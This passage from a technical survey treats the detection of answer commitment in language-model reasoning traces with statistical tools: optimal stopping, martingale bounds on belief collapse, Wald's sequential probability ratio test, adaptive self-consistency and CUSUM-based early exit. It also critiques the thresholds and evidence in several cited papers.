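If πₜ is the probability that the last zero has passed, waiting one more step adds 2πₜ − 1 to the expected error. This is negative when πₜ is below one half, so the monitor should keep waiting. Waiting can still be worthwhile when πₜ is just above one half, because πₜ may fall again. du Toit and colleagues prove that the best rule is to stop when the path reaches either of two curved boundaries, which close in on zero as the end approaches. Without drift, the boundaries are ±z√(time remaining), where z is about 1.12, and the path reaches them when πₜ is about 74%.

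The required lead shrinks because less time is left to reverse it. For a path without drift that runs from time 0 to time 1, a formula in Nikeghbali's survey gives the probability that the last zero has passed. If the path is at 0.5, that probability is 42% at time 0.19, 68% at time 0.75 and 99% at time 0.96.

These boundaries wouldn't transfer directly to a reasoning trace, because its total length is usually unknown and the readings can jump. The calculation also penalizes early and late alarms equally. If the penalty for each step of earliness were nine times the penalty for each step of delay, the break-even value of πₜ would rise from one half to 0.9. We can still use the general approach, which is to replace the unobservable date with the probability that it has passed and then decide how much certainty to require.

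### How often a confident answer changes later

A monitor may find it easier to estimate the probability that the final answer will be A. Call this pₜ. If it is calibrated with respect to everything the monitor has observed, then A turns out to be the final answer in 88% of the cases where the observations give a probability of 88%. Such a probability is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is its present value:

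E[pₜ₊₁ | Fₜ] = pₜ.

If one could predict that the estimate would rise at the next step, the present estimate would already be too low.

This property limits how often a confident belief can collapse. Suppose the current probability is p, and consider the remaining doubt, 1 − pₜ. Follow the trace until the doubt first reaches one half or the trace ends. Because the doubt is also a martingale, its average at that point is still 1 − p. It is at least one half in the cases where the belief collapsed, and at least zero in the others. Therefore,

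1 − p ≥ ½ · P(pₜ ever falls to one half or below),

and the probability of a collapse is at most 2(1 − p). That is 24% at p = 0.88 and 2% at p = 0.99. The bound also covers questions with more than two options, since no other answer can overtake one that holds more than half of the probability.

The chance of a collapse also has a lower limit, because the final answer will differ from A with probability 1 − p, and in those cases the belief must drop to zero by the end. At p = 0.88, the chance is therefore between 12% and 24%. It is 12% if the belief stays at 0.88 and then jumps straight to 0 or 1.

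The upper figure comes from one of Nikeghbali's examples, in which a Brownian path starts at zero and ends when it reaches 1 or −1. If the path is at B, the probability that it has already left zero for the last time is |B|. Setting B = 2p − 1 converts the position to a belief p, so B = 0 is an even split. For p above one half, the chance of returning to an even split is then 1 − (2p − 1), or 2(1 − p). This is twice the chance of ending at p = 0, because a belief that moves without jumps has to pass through one half on its way to zero, and half of the beliefs that reach one half end at one instead.

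The bound applies to a calibrated belief about the final answer, and the model may give a different answer when forced to stop. Wang and Zhu's examples suggest that a forced answer may be an intermediate value even when the model is very likely to finish with the right answer. The forced answer could then change several times while pₜ stayed high.

The model's own probabilities may not be calibrated either. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple live rule that required a probability of about 88% before stopping, but on the even-or-odd questions its answer matched the final answer only about 52% of the time. If the probabilities were calibrated, the answers would have matched at least 88% of the time on average, so the bound can't be applied to the raw log-odds.

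*Martingale Score* (2025) tests the martingale property directly. It reports that language models' changes of belief during reasoning were consistently predictable from their prior beliefs, and that the models tended to move further towards the view they already held. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites earlier experiments on simple synthetic data in which modern language models also violated the property. If readings drift towards the leading answer, reversals may be rarer than the bound allows. Zhang and colleagues' results show an error in the opposite direction, so researchers would need to check calibration for each model and type of task.

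### Changepoints and delayed alarms

Classical sequential detection methods look for a changepoint, the step at which the observations begin to follow a different probability distribution. A random changepoint is generally not a stopping time either. (A fixed but unknown changepoint is trivially a stopping time, but its value is still unavailable to the monitor.) Xie therefore keeps the unknown changepoint separate from the alarm time.

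Suppose someone replaces a fair coin with one that lands heads 90% of the time, starting at toss 51. A head on that toss shows very little, because a fair coin would land heads half the time. Nine heads in the next ten tosses would be much stronger evidence, because a fair coin gives nine or more only about 1% of the time. An alarm can therefore sound some tosses after the change, even though nobody could have recognised the change when it happened.

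Commitment differs from the coin example because whether the model has committed by step 6 depends on its later answers, as the two traces show, while later tosses can't alter whether the coin was already replaced. To treat commitment as a changepoint, a researcher has to assume that the readings change once the model commits, for example that confidence rises or the answer changes less often. The alarm is then evidence that the model has entered a more stable phase, though its answer could still change later.

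### Using hindsight to calibrate a monitor

A monitor can learn from finished traces and still stop at a valid stopping time, as long as it doesn't need the end of the current trace when it runs. Scalena and colleagues train their probes on labels that depend on the final answer and the final confidence. Once trained, a probe reads only the activations from the current step and a fixed number of earlier steps. The system exits after a set number of consecutive predictions that the model has reached its final answer. That exit is a stopping time because the hindsight in the labels came from other traces, and training ended before the current trace began.

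By contrast, a monitor that used (pᵢ − p₀)/(pₙ − p₀) would not work live, because pₙ, the confidence at the end of the current trace, is not yet known. Replaying a trace several times with different text after step t can reveal such errors, since every decision up to step t should stay the same. In the two-trace example, any valid monitor with fixed settings must behave identically on both traces through step 6 if everything it reads up to then is the same.

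Choosing traces in hindsight can also distort calibration. Scalena and colleagues filter traces based partly on the confidence at the end of the trace. A live monitor can't apply such a filter before the trace ends, so an error rate measured only on traces that pass may not hold in use.

Setting a threshold from the confidence observed at hindsight commitment dates is also a mistake, because those readings omit the earlier occasions when the model was just as confident and later changed its answer. In the invented trace, confidence in "yes" was 0.60 at the last change, but a monitor with that threshold would have raised an alarm before the first step, when the probability of "no" was 0.70. Researchers can estimate a live rule's error rate by running it from the start of each finished trace and counting how often the answer changes after the alarm.

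## The sequential probability ratio test

A monitor can't be certain that the model has committed, so it needs a rule for how much evidence is enough. The sequential probability ratio test is the classic rule for choosing between two fixed hypotheses. It takes one observation at a time and keeps the error rates close to limits set in advance. If the observations are independent, it also needs the fewest on average. The test works well for measuring how strongly a model favours an answer at one fixed point in a trace, but readings from a trace that is still growing break its assumptions.

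### Two hypotheses and two thresholds

Abraham Wald introduced the test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). It compares two hypotheses, H₀ and H₁, each of which assigns a definite probability to every possible observation. After n independent observations, the running log-likelihood ratio is

Sₙ = Σ log [P(Xᵢ | H₁) / P(Xᵢ | H₀)], summed over i = 1, …, n.

The sum starts at zero, rises with each observation that is more probable under H₁, and falls with each one that is more probable under H₀. The user chooses two error rates. α is the acceptable probability of choosing H₁ when H₀ is true, and β is the acceptable probability of choosing H₀ when H₁ is true. The test continues while

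log(β/(1 − α)) < Sₙ < log((1 − β)/α).

It chooses H₁ if the sum reaches the upper threshold and H₀ if it reaches the lower one.

The thresholds follow from a short argument, given in a set of MIT lecture notes, *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003). Let B be the likelihood ratio at the upper threshold. Every sequence of observations that ends the test there is at least B times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. Adding up all these sequences shows that the test chooses H₁ at least B times as often when H₁ is true as when H₀ is true. If α′ and β′ are the actual error rates, then

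1 − β′ ≥ Bα′, or α′ ≤ (1 − β′)/B.

If the ratio always landed exactly on a threshold, this would be an equality, and B = (1 − β)/α would give the desired error rates. In practice, the last observation usually carries the ratio past the threshold. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) points out that Wald's thresholds therefore guarantee only α′ ≤ α/(1 − β) and β′ ≤ β/(1 − α). One of the two error rates can exceed its limit, though their sum cannot exceed α + β. Thresholds of log(1/α) and log β on the log ratio keep both error rates within their limits, but the test may take longer.

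In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948), Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates at least as low as the sequential test's needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The lecture notes call this unexpectedly strong, because one might expect to save observations under one hypothesis by using more under the other. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and identically distributed, and that one of the two hypotheses is true. If neither is true, the test may be slow.

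### Sampling answers at one frozen prefix

Suppose a researcher freezes a trace at some step and notes the most probable forced answer. The researcher then samples more forced answers from the same prefix to test whether the leading answer has a probability of 0.9 (H₁) or 0.6 (H₀), with α = 0.05 and β = 0.10. The samples are independent because each starts from the same prefix with fresh randomness.

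An agreement with the leading answer adds log(0.9/0.6) = 0.405 to the sum, and a disagreement adds log(0.1/0.4) = −1.386. The thresholds are log(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 and log(0.10/0.95) = −2.25. Seven straight agreements give 2.84, just below the upper threshold, so the test accepts 0.9 after eight. Two straight disagreements give −2.77, which is below the lower threshold, so the test rejects 0.9 in favour of 0.6. One disagreement cancels more than three agreements, so a run with a single early disagreement needs 11 agreements to reach the upper threshold.

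Adding up the probabilities of all possible sequences gives actual error rates of about 4.1% and 6.4%, both within their limits. The test takes about 12 samples on average if the true probability is 0.9 and about 8 if it is 0.6. A test with a fixed number of samples would need 17 to meet the same limits.

The true probability may be neither 0.6 nor 0.9. If it is about 0.77, the sum on average neither rises nor falls, and either verdict is likely. Accepting 0.9 therefore means only that the samples fit 0.9 much better than 0.6.

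Sampling is also unnecessary when a monitor can calculate the log-odds exactly, as Zhang and colleagues do. The test is more useful when a monitor has access only to the text, or when many differently worded outputs count as the same answer.

### Deciding how many answers to draw

Researchers have mostly applied sequential tests to self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question many times and the most frequent final answer is returned. The model usually answers 40 or 64 times, which is wasteful if the first few answers all agree. In *CONSOL*, Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025) used Wald's test to stop earlier. Their method, ConSol, tests whether the two most frequent answers are equally likely or one is more likely. The table compares it with always drawing 40 answers.

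| Problems | Model | Accuracy with 40 answers | Accuracy with ConSol | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | o3-mini, low effort | 70.0% | 80.0% | 63.9% |
| AIME 2024 | o3-mini, medium effort | 90.0% | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| AIME 2024 | o3-mini, high effort | 96.7% | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | o3-mini, low effort | 68.2% | 66.7% | 86.2% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | GPT-4o mini | 94.2% | 93.5% | 88.6% |

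The savings are large, and accuracy mostly stays within two points. The ten-point gain in the first row is three of 30 problems, and it may come from letting ConSol draw up to 256 answers when the model was inconsistent.

ConSol's savings come with a very weak statistical guarantee. It tests a share of 0.5 for the leading answer against 0.5001, with β set to about 0.95. Each vote for the leader then adds about 0.0002 to the sum, and each vote for the runner-up subtracts about the same. The upper threshold is about 0.00048, so the rule stops when the leader is three votes ahead. If two answers are equally likely, one will almost always get three votes ahead within 256 draws, so the rule would nearly always find a leader where none exists. ConSol presents control of such false positives as an advantage over earlier methods, but at these settings Fischer and Ramdas's bound on the false positive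 rate, α/(1 − β), is almost 100%.

In one of the paper's examples, a variant of ConSol stopped on thin evidence. After 63 answers to a geometry problem, the leading answer had nine votes and three rivals had six each. The leading answer was correct, but it had only a seventh of the votes. *CITE* (2026), which develops a stricter test for the most frequent answer, notes that the most frequent answer can be well ahead of every rival and still have less support than all the others combined.

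A Bayesian approach can use what is already known about how consistent the model tends to be. In *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026), Huang, Ma and Zhou stop once the probability that the leader is truly the most frequent answer reaches 1 − δ. If only two answers are possible and the more frequent one is known to have probability p₁, the rule is to stop when the leader is ahead by at least

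log((1 − δ)/δ) / log(p₁/(1 − p₁))

votes. With δ = 0.05, a lead of two votes is enough if p₁ is 0.9, but it takes eight if p₁ is 0.6.

With more possible answers, the exact calculation quickly becomes too slow. Huang and colleagues prove that counting votes for the leader, the runner-up and everything else combined is enough if the answer probabilities are known, even if which probability belongs to which answer is not. As δ approaches zero, this needs no more samples than the exact rule, to leading order. They simulated a question with eight possible answers, the most frequent having a probability of 50%. With a 95% confidence target, their method drew 12.4 answers on average, while an earlier method, Adaptive-Consistency, drew 24.6. Part of the saving comes from exceeding the target by less, since the new method found the most frequent answer 96.4% of the time and the earlier one 99.5%.

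On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the method used a typical spread of answers learned from other questions. With a 99% target, the average number of draws fell from 8.0 to 6.2 for Qwen-2.5-72B, from 7.6 to 5.1 for GPT-4o mini and from 12.0 to 9.1 for Llama-3.1-405B. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. With a 95% target, the method stopped after a single answer for Qwen and GPT-4o mini. A single answer gives no information about how consistent the model is on that question, so the confidence came entirely from the other questions.

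These experiments redrew answers at random from 40 recorded ones per question, which guaranteed that the draws were independent. More importantly, both ConSol and the Bayesian method decide how many answers to draw. *MARS* (2026) groups the Bayesian method with those that save computation by drawing fewer complete samples, and *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that it observes only the final answers. Both methods receive an observation only after a trace ends, so neither can detect when the model committed to an answer within that trace.

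### A verdict about one prefix

The frozen-prefix test is run inside a trace, but it covers only the current step. In the Python example from Boppana and colleagues, a thousand forced answers at step 37 would have given a very precise estimate of the model's preference there, but no sign that the preference would change at step 38. Lowering α wouldn't help, because it reduces only sampling error.

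Models could give some sums before any reasoning. For the same reason, Dalton treats this as a sign that information about the answer was available, not that the model had settled on it.

Sampling free continuations instead of forced answers would bring the test closer to measuring commitment, because it would concern the probability of the final answer. But each continuation has to run to the end of the trace, and the test needs about 12 of them when the true probability is 0.9. That would usually take far more compute than early exit could save. The previous section also showed that even a calibrated probability of 0.9 can later collapse.

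### One reading from each step

A monitor could instead take one forced answer at each step of the actual trace and add up the evidence as it goes. These readings are not independent, because each prefix contains all the earlier ones. *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, for example, took about 77 forced answers per decision, at prefixes typically 20 tokens apart. At that spacing, two successive prefixes a thousand tokens into a trace share about 98% of their text.

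A simple model shows how misleading this can be. Suppose each reading repeats the previous one with probability 0.8, and is otherwise a fresh draw that agrees with the leading answer with probability 0.6 or 0.9. Under H₀, the chance of eight straight agreements is

0.6 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6)⁷ ≈ 0.33,

compared with 0.017 for independent readings. Eight agreements would therefore wrongly trigger the upper threshold in a third of such traces. The correct likelihood ratio for those eight readings is only 2.3, not 25.6, and it would take 41 straight agreements to reach the threshold.

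The remedy is to use the probability of each reading given all the previous ones:

Sₙ = Σ log [P(Xᵢ | X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁, H₁) / P(Xᵢ | X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁, H₀)].

The error bounds still hold with this sum because their proof compares the probabilities of whole sequences, but the optimality proof no longer works. In *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues explain that the statistician Tze Leung Lai proved a weaker result in 1981. The test is close to optimal as the error limits approach zero, provided that the average log-likelihood ratio per observation converges quickly enough to a fixed value. A reasoning trace may end long before the average converges, and running the test would first require estimating all the conditional probabilities.

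Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, avoid specifying these probabilities. They multiply evidence from successive chunks of one trace, allowing for dependence between them, and stop when the product reaches 1/α. Their null hypothesis is that a signal, such as how long the answer has stayed the same, does not tend to exceed its slow-moving average. If that is true, the probability of ever stopping is at most α. But if an answer holds steady for many chunks and then changes, the signal really did rise, so the bound doesn't cover the mistake of stopping before the change. They acknowledge that the bound does not limit the chance of stopping on a wrong answer.

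Even with independent readings, the test would have another problem. It assumes that the same hypothesis holds from the first observation, but commitment usually begins partway through the trace. Suppose that readings agree with the eventual answer 60% of the time during the first 20 steps and 90% of the time after that. In about 91% of traces, the test stops by step 20 and chooses the 0.6 hypothesis. That choice is correct for those steps, but the test ends before the change it was meant to detect.

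Removing the lower threshold keeps the test running, but the early evidence still counts against commitment. The sum falls by an average of 0.31 per step before the change and rises by 0.23 per step after it. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that such a sum is lowest at roughly the time of the change. Here it would be about −6.2 at step 20 and would need about 40 more steps to reach 2.89, compared with 13 if it had started from zero. The delay grows the longer the model deliberates before committing. The CUSUM procedure removes this deficit by resetting the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative. This makes the procedure a series of Wald's tests run one after another, as *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* (2016) notes.

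## CUSUM applied to a reasoning trace

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", adapts Wald's test to detect a change partway through a sequence by resetting the running total to zero whenever it turns negative. If the readings are independent and their distributions are known, no rule with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) used CUSUM to end reasoning early in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* and saved about a tenth of the tokens, but they set their thresholds far above the theoretically recommended values and did not measure delay or false alarms.

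### A test that restarts at zero

Suppose the readings follow a density f₀ before an unknown step ν, and a density f₁ from step ν onwards. The reading at step t contributes

Zₜ = log [f₁(Xₜ) / f₀(Xₜ)].

The plain sum Sₜ = Z₁ + … + Zₜ tends to fall before the change and rise after it. The evidence for a change is therefore the height of the sum above its lowest point so far:

Wₜ = Sₜ − min(S₀, S₁, …, Sₜ), with S₀ = 0.

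A monitor doesn't need to store the earlier sums, because the same quantity follows from a recursion:

W₀ = 0, Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ).

CUSUM raises the alarm at τ = min { t : Wₜ ≥ h }, where h is a threshold chosen in advance. Since Wₜ depends only on past and present readings, τ is a stopping time.

Ewan Page introduced this procedure in 1954. *Practical Properties of the CUSUM Process* (Baron and Malov, 2025) notes that the same recursion describes a queue, which grows with arrivals, shrinks with departures and can't fall below zero. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) derives it from maximum likelihood. At each step, the monitor compares "no change yet" with a change starting at each earlier step, and keeps the starting point that best fits the readings.

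As an example, suppose the readings are entropies of the forced answer. They are normal with mean 1.0 before the change, mean 0.2 after it, and standard deviation 0.4 throughout. (Entropy can't be negative, so the normal curve is only a convenient approximation.) Then

Z = [(H − 1.0)² − (H − 0.2)²] / (2 × 0.4²) = 3 − 5H.

An entropy of 0.6, halfway between the two means, adds nothing to the sum. Lower values count towards a change, and higher values against it. In the following trace, the change comes at step 5 and the threshold is h = ln 100, or about 4.6.

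| Step | Entropy H | Z = 3 − 5H | Plain sum S | CUSUM W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −1.5 | −4.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | −3.0 | −5.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | −4.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 6.0 |

The alarm comes at step 7, two steps after the change. A rule that stopped at the first entropy of 0.3 or less would have stopped at step 3, but CUSUM discards that dip when the entropy rises again. The plain sum is only 0.5 at step 7, because it still includes the negative total from the first four steps. If it kept rising by 2 per step, it would cross the threshold at step 10.

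### Run length and worst-case delay

The threshold controls how often false alarms occur. The usual measure is the average run length, which is the mean number of steps before an alarm when the change never happens. A lower bound on it follows from Wald's argument. Each time the sum returns to zero, CUSUM begins a new test that ends either back at zero or at h. Without a change, the chance that any one test reaches h is at most e⁻ʰ, so it takes at least eʰ tests on average to produce a false alarm. Each test uses at least one reading, and therefore

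E∞[τ] ≥ eʰ,

where the subscript ∞ means that the change never comes. A threshold of ln 100 guarantees an average of at least 100 steps. In the entropy example, the true figure is about 500, largely because the last reading tends to carry the sum well past the threshold.

Delay is harder to reduce to one number, because it depends on when the change comes and on the readings before it. Gary Lorden, whose early work on changepoints Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, trace largely to collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, proposed judging a rule by its worst case:

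worst-case delay = sup over ν of ess sup E_ν[(τ − ν)⁺ | F_ν₋₁].

The inner term is the average delay when the change comes at step ν, given everything observed before that step. An early alarm counts as zero delay. The "ess sup" takes the worst case over those earlier observations, ignoring any histories with probability zero, and the "sup" takes the worst case over changepoints.

CUSUM is slowest on average to detect a change when its sum is zero as the change arrives, since any positive sum is already closer to the threshold. Its worst-case delay is therefore its average delay starting from zero, which is about two steps in the entropy example. The plain sum has no finite worst-case delay, because it can be arbitrarily far below zero when the change arrives.

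Although this criterion may seem too pessimistic, it has the advantage of allowing the changepoint in a reasoning trace to depend on earlier readings. *Quickest Change Detection* explains that it covers an adversary who watches the readings and picks the worst moment for the change. A reasoning model isn't an adversary, but what it has already written influences when it commits, so assuming the changepoint is independent of earlier readings would be hard to justify.

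In 1971, Lorden proved that any rule with an average run length of at least γ has a worst-case delay of at least

(ln γ / D)(1 + o(1)) as γ → ∞,

where o(1) stands for an error that vanishes in the limit. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀, or in other words the average of Z after the change. After the change, each reading adds D to the sum on average, and the sum has to reach about ln γ, so the alarm takes about ln γ / D readings. In the entropy example, D = 3 − 5 × 0.2 = 2, and ln 100 / 2 is about 2.3 steps.

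Lorden also showed that CUSUM attains this bound in the limit. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is optimal for every γ. If the threshold gives CUSUM an average run length of exactly γ, no other rule with an average run length of at least γ has a smaller worst-case delay.

Moustakides's result requires independent readings, one permanent change, and known densities f₀ and f₁. Nie and Yue (2026) point out in *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* that the result no longer applies when the distributions are not fully known. For a reasoning trace, a researcher has to estimate both densities.

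### Two regions of entropy

Xu and colleagues forced an answer every 128 tokens and took as their reading the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the tokens of that answer. An interval of 64 tokens gave nearly identical accuracy but needed twice as many forced answers, and an interval of 256 tokens lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

They model each trace as an "Uncertainty Region", where entropies follow the density f₀, followed by a "Confidence Region", where entropies follow f₁. They estimated both densities for each language model with histograms of entropies from 100 traces on coding, maths, science and logic problems. The switch between regions came 30% to 34% of the way through the trace on easy problems and 52% to 56% on hard ones. When forced to answer, the models were correct less than 20% of the time before the switch and more than 60% of the time after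 it.

Xu and colleagues describe the switch as abrupt, but their main plot is weak evidence for this because it averages traces aligned at their sharpest fall in entropy. They also plot six individual traces. Several of these are more persuasive because entropy falls from a high plateau to a low one without any averaging.

The early-exit experiments tested CUSUM on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (DeepSeek-7B), Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and Qwen3-14B. The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The experiments compared CUSUM with DEER, which exits when the model is confident in a trial answer, and with Dynasor, which exits when the answer repeats. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three problem sets, with the reduction in tokens in brackets.

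| Model | Full traces | CUSUM | DEER | Dynasor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 45.0% | 44.4% (15.5%) | 40.0% (14.7%) | 36.4% (11.3%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.3% | 73.3% (5.6%) | 72.3% (4.2%) | 70.9% (5.6%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.7% | 71.5% (11.1%) | 67.1% (10.3%) | 68.8% (10.6%) |
| Average | 64.3% | 63.06% (10.1%) | 59.78% (9.1%) | 58.70% (8.7%) |

CUSUM was more accurate than both alternatives on every model and saved at least as many tokens on average. It also outperformed them on the 2025 AIME problems when Xu and colleagues varied each method's main setting. But it was less accurate than using full traces, by 1.3 points on average and by 3.75 points for Qwen3-14B on the 2024 AIME problems.

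The paper's headline token reduction of 11.1% is for Qwen3-14B alone. Averaging the token counts over all three models gives a reduction of 10.1%.

Part of CUSUM's lead over Dynasor comes from DeepSeek-7B on GPQA-Diamond, where Dynasor scored 19.3%. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%, so some of Dynasor's answers may have been malformed or unreadable. If Dynasor had matched the full-trace accuracy of 38.4% there, its overall average would have risen by about two points, to 60.8%, which is still below CUSUM's.

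The forced answers add little to the running time, but the evidence comes from a different model than the one Xu and colleagues name. They say they timed Qwen3-4B on the 2025 AIME problems, but the accuracies and token counts in the latency table match the DeepSeek-7B results for all four methods. In that table, CUSUM reduced the average time by 17%, from 504 to 419 seconds, while using 19% fewer tokens. The time saving for Qwen3-4B would presumably be smaller, since CUSUM removed only 8.6% of its tokens on the same problems.

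Xu and colleagues kept the same threshold for each model when they moved to other tasks. With Qwen3-4B, CUSUM saved 12.3% of tokens on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, and accuracy fell by 0.85 points. On LiveCodeBench, where the model predicts the output of a program, it saved 9.6% of tokens, but accuracy fell by 4.3 points, from 90.9% to 86.6%.

They also used the final CUSUM value to weight votes among finished traces. With 64 traces per problem, this beat an ordinary majority vote by up to 3.33 percentage points on the 2025 AIME problems, or one problem in 30. The voting needs complete traces, so the result provides little evidence about live detection.

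### Thresholds far above the theory

Under the run-length bound, a threshold of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, should keep false alarms at least 1,000 readings apart on average. That is well above the average of about 177 readings in a full trace from Qwen3-4B on the 2025 AIME problems. Xu and colleagues used thresholds between 5 and 18 times higher than 6.9, which they chose by tuning on 100 sample problems for the largest token saving that preserved accuracy.

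The next table shows the expected delay at these thresholds. The delay is h/D, which Xu and colleagues also calculate, and the table gives it in tokens, at 128 tokens per reading.

| Model | D | Threshold h | Expected delay (readings) | Expected delay (tokens) | Average full trace on GPQA-Diamond (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.87 | 35 | 40 | 5,100 | 8,637 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.31 | 125 | 95 | 12,200 | 9,442 |
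| Qwen3-14B | 1.02 | 65 | 64 | 8,200 | 5,988 |

For both Qwen models, the expected delay is longer than the average GPQA-Diamond trace. A typical trace would end before the alarm even if the model entered the Confidence Region at the first token, so the savings of 4% to 5% on that benchmark probably come from unusually long traces. Even the lowest threshold, 35, corresponds to an average run length of at least e³⁵, or more than 10¹⁵ readings, between false alarms. That is far more protection than a reasoning trace needs, so the tuning must have been compensating for something missing from the theory.

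Xu and colleagues explain the high thresholds as a safety margin, because accuracy kept improving for about 20 readings after the switch. This accounts for only part of the gap, since 20 extra readings would add about 26 to the sum for Qwen3-4B, and its threshold is 125.

Their explanation also shows that the entropy switch and answer commitment are different events. If accuracy is still rising after the switch, some answers are still changing. A monitor that detected the switch immediately would have no delay under the two-region model, but it would falsely signal commitment on every trace whose answer later changed. A later alarm can therefore be better, which Lorden's criterion doesn't account for.

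The paper's stated objective is the shortest worst-case delay for a given average run length, but neither the main results nor the appendix includes measurements of either quantity on real traces. The delays in the table above are calculated from the asymptotic formula.

The reported savings give a rough idea of the actual delay. On hard problems, 44% to 48% of the trace came after the switch, but CUSUM removed only 6% to 16% of the tokens. If the test problems resembled the hard calibration problems, 28% to 40% of the trace fell between the switch and the exit. That range includes traces on which the alarm never sounded, so it reflects missed detections as well as delay.

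The closest evidence on false alarms is an appendix table for DeepSeek-7B on the 2025 AIME problems. Of the traces that were correct at full length, 95.7% were still correct with early exit, and the average length fell from 7,516 to 6,541 tokens. If Xu and colleagues replayed the same traces, the other 4.3% stopped on an answer that the model would later have changed.

The true false alarm rate may well be higher. Among traces that ended with a wrong answer, early exit saved 20.4% of the tokens and accuracy stayed at zero. These figures don't show whether the model would have switched to a different wrong answer had it continued, and stopping it before such a switch would also be a false alarm.

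### Readings that repeat each other

The dependence between successive forced answers affects CUSUM as well as Wald's test. If each reading in the entropy example repeats the previous one with probability 0.8, as in the earlier model, the average run length falls from about 500 steps to fewer than 100, so the guarantee fails. One low draw is often enough to cause an alarm because it repeats. An entropy of 0.3 adds 1.5 each time, so four such readings in a row bring the sum to 6.0.

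As with Wald's test, the bound still holds if each Z is computed conditional on all the earlier readings. *Quickest Change Detection* describes this version of CUSUM. In the example, an exact repeat would add nothing, because it is equally likely under both hypotheses. CUSUM can still perform well if the form of the dependence is known. In *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017) studied readings that each depend on the one before, and found CUSUM close to optimal and slightly better than the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. But Xu and colleagues use two histograms of individual entropies, which don't show how one reading depends on the last.

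They defend this by citing a proof that CUSUM-type detectors can still eventually identify a shift in the mean when readings are dependent, but the proof doesn't establish that false alarms are eʰ readings apart. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) shows how much dependence can affect false alarms in a related CUSUM test for finished series. Dependence multiplies the variance of the test statistic by about 1 + 2Σρₖ, where ρₖ is the correlation between readings k steps apart. If the correlation is 0.8 between neighbours and fades geometrically, the variance is nine times what it would be for independent readings, so the threshold has to triple.

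Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how quickly detectors could find the first token of a passage in language model text that human annotators had marked as hallucinated, with false alarms at least 100 tokens apart on average. Lorden's formula gave a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors, which used learned scores, caught only about 30% of the hallucinated passages, and took 11 to 13 tokens on those they caught.

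Most of that gap came from scores that separated the two kinds of text poorly. But neighbouring scores also had a correlation of 0.94, which made raising the threshold much less effective at reducing false alarms. If the scores had been independent, raising the threshold by 4.6 would have made false alarms about 80 times rarer. Itkin's fitted curve implies that it made them only about 1.2 times rarer.

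Xu and colleagues took readings 128 tokens apart, so neighbouring readings are probably less correlated than in Itkin's data. Such correlation would still help to explain why they needed such high thresholds. In their work on industrial data, Nie and Yue address the problem more directly by resampling whole blocks of readings from before the change to set the threshold, which preserves the local dependence. For reasoning traces, the equivalent would be to run CUSUM on the text before commitment in many finished traces and count the alarms.

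### Estimated densities and short traces

Fitting the densities also requires dividing the calibration traces into two regions. Xu and colleagues align their plots at the sharpest fall in entropy, which can be identified only once a trace is complete. The quality of Z then depends on whether the same division suits new problems. A histogram also doesn't record how long low entropy lasts. Ten isolated low readings and ten consecutive ones have the same effect on f₀, but only the consecutive ones are likely to cause a false alarm.

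The optimality theory is also of little use for traces of ordinary length. Lorden's bound holds as γ grows without limit, and it can be noticeably off when γ is small. In the entropy example the bound is 2.3 steps, but CUSUM with the same threshold takes only about 2 on average.

The average run length is similarly awkward because it is defined for a trace that continues indefinitely without a change. *Changepoint detection for dependent Gaussian sequences* (2013) points out that fixing this average doesn't limit how much the time to a false alarm varies. With an average of 500 steps, about 6% of false alarms would come within the first 30.

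### Confidence that doesn't last

The two-region model assumes that a trace never leaves the Confidence Region after entering it. Xu and colleagues tested this using the sign of Z. In 36% of traces, Z stayed positive after it first became positive. In 63%, it later turned negative at least once, which they interpret as a return to the Uncertainty Region. In the remaining 1%, Z was never positive.

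If that interpretation is right, the single-switch model fails for most traces. However, the test can't distinguish a real return from noise. The seven-reading example has exactly one change, but it would count as oscillating because Z is positive at step 3 and negative at step 4. In that example, each reading before the change has a 16% chance of a positive Z. With 20 such readings, about 97% of traces would have at least one positive Z before the change, and nearly all of those would count as oscillating.

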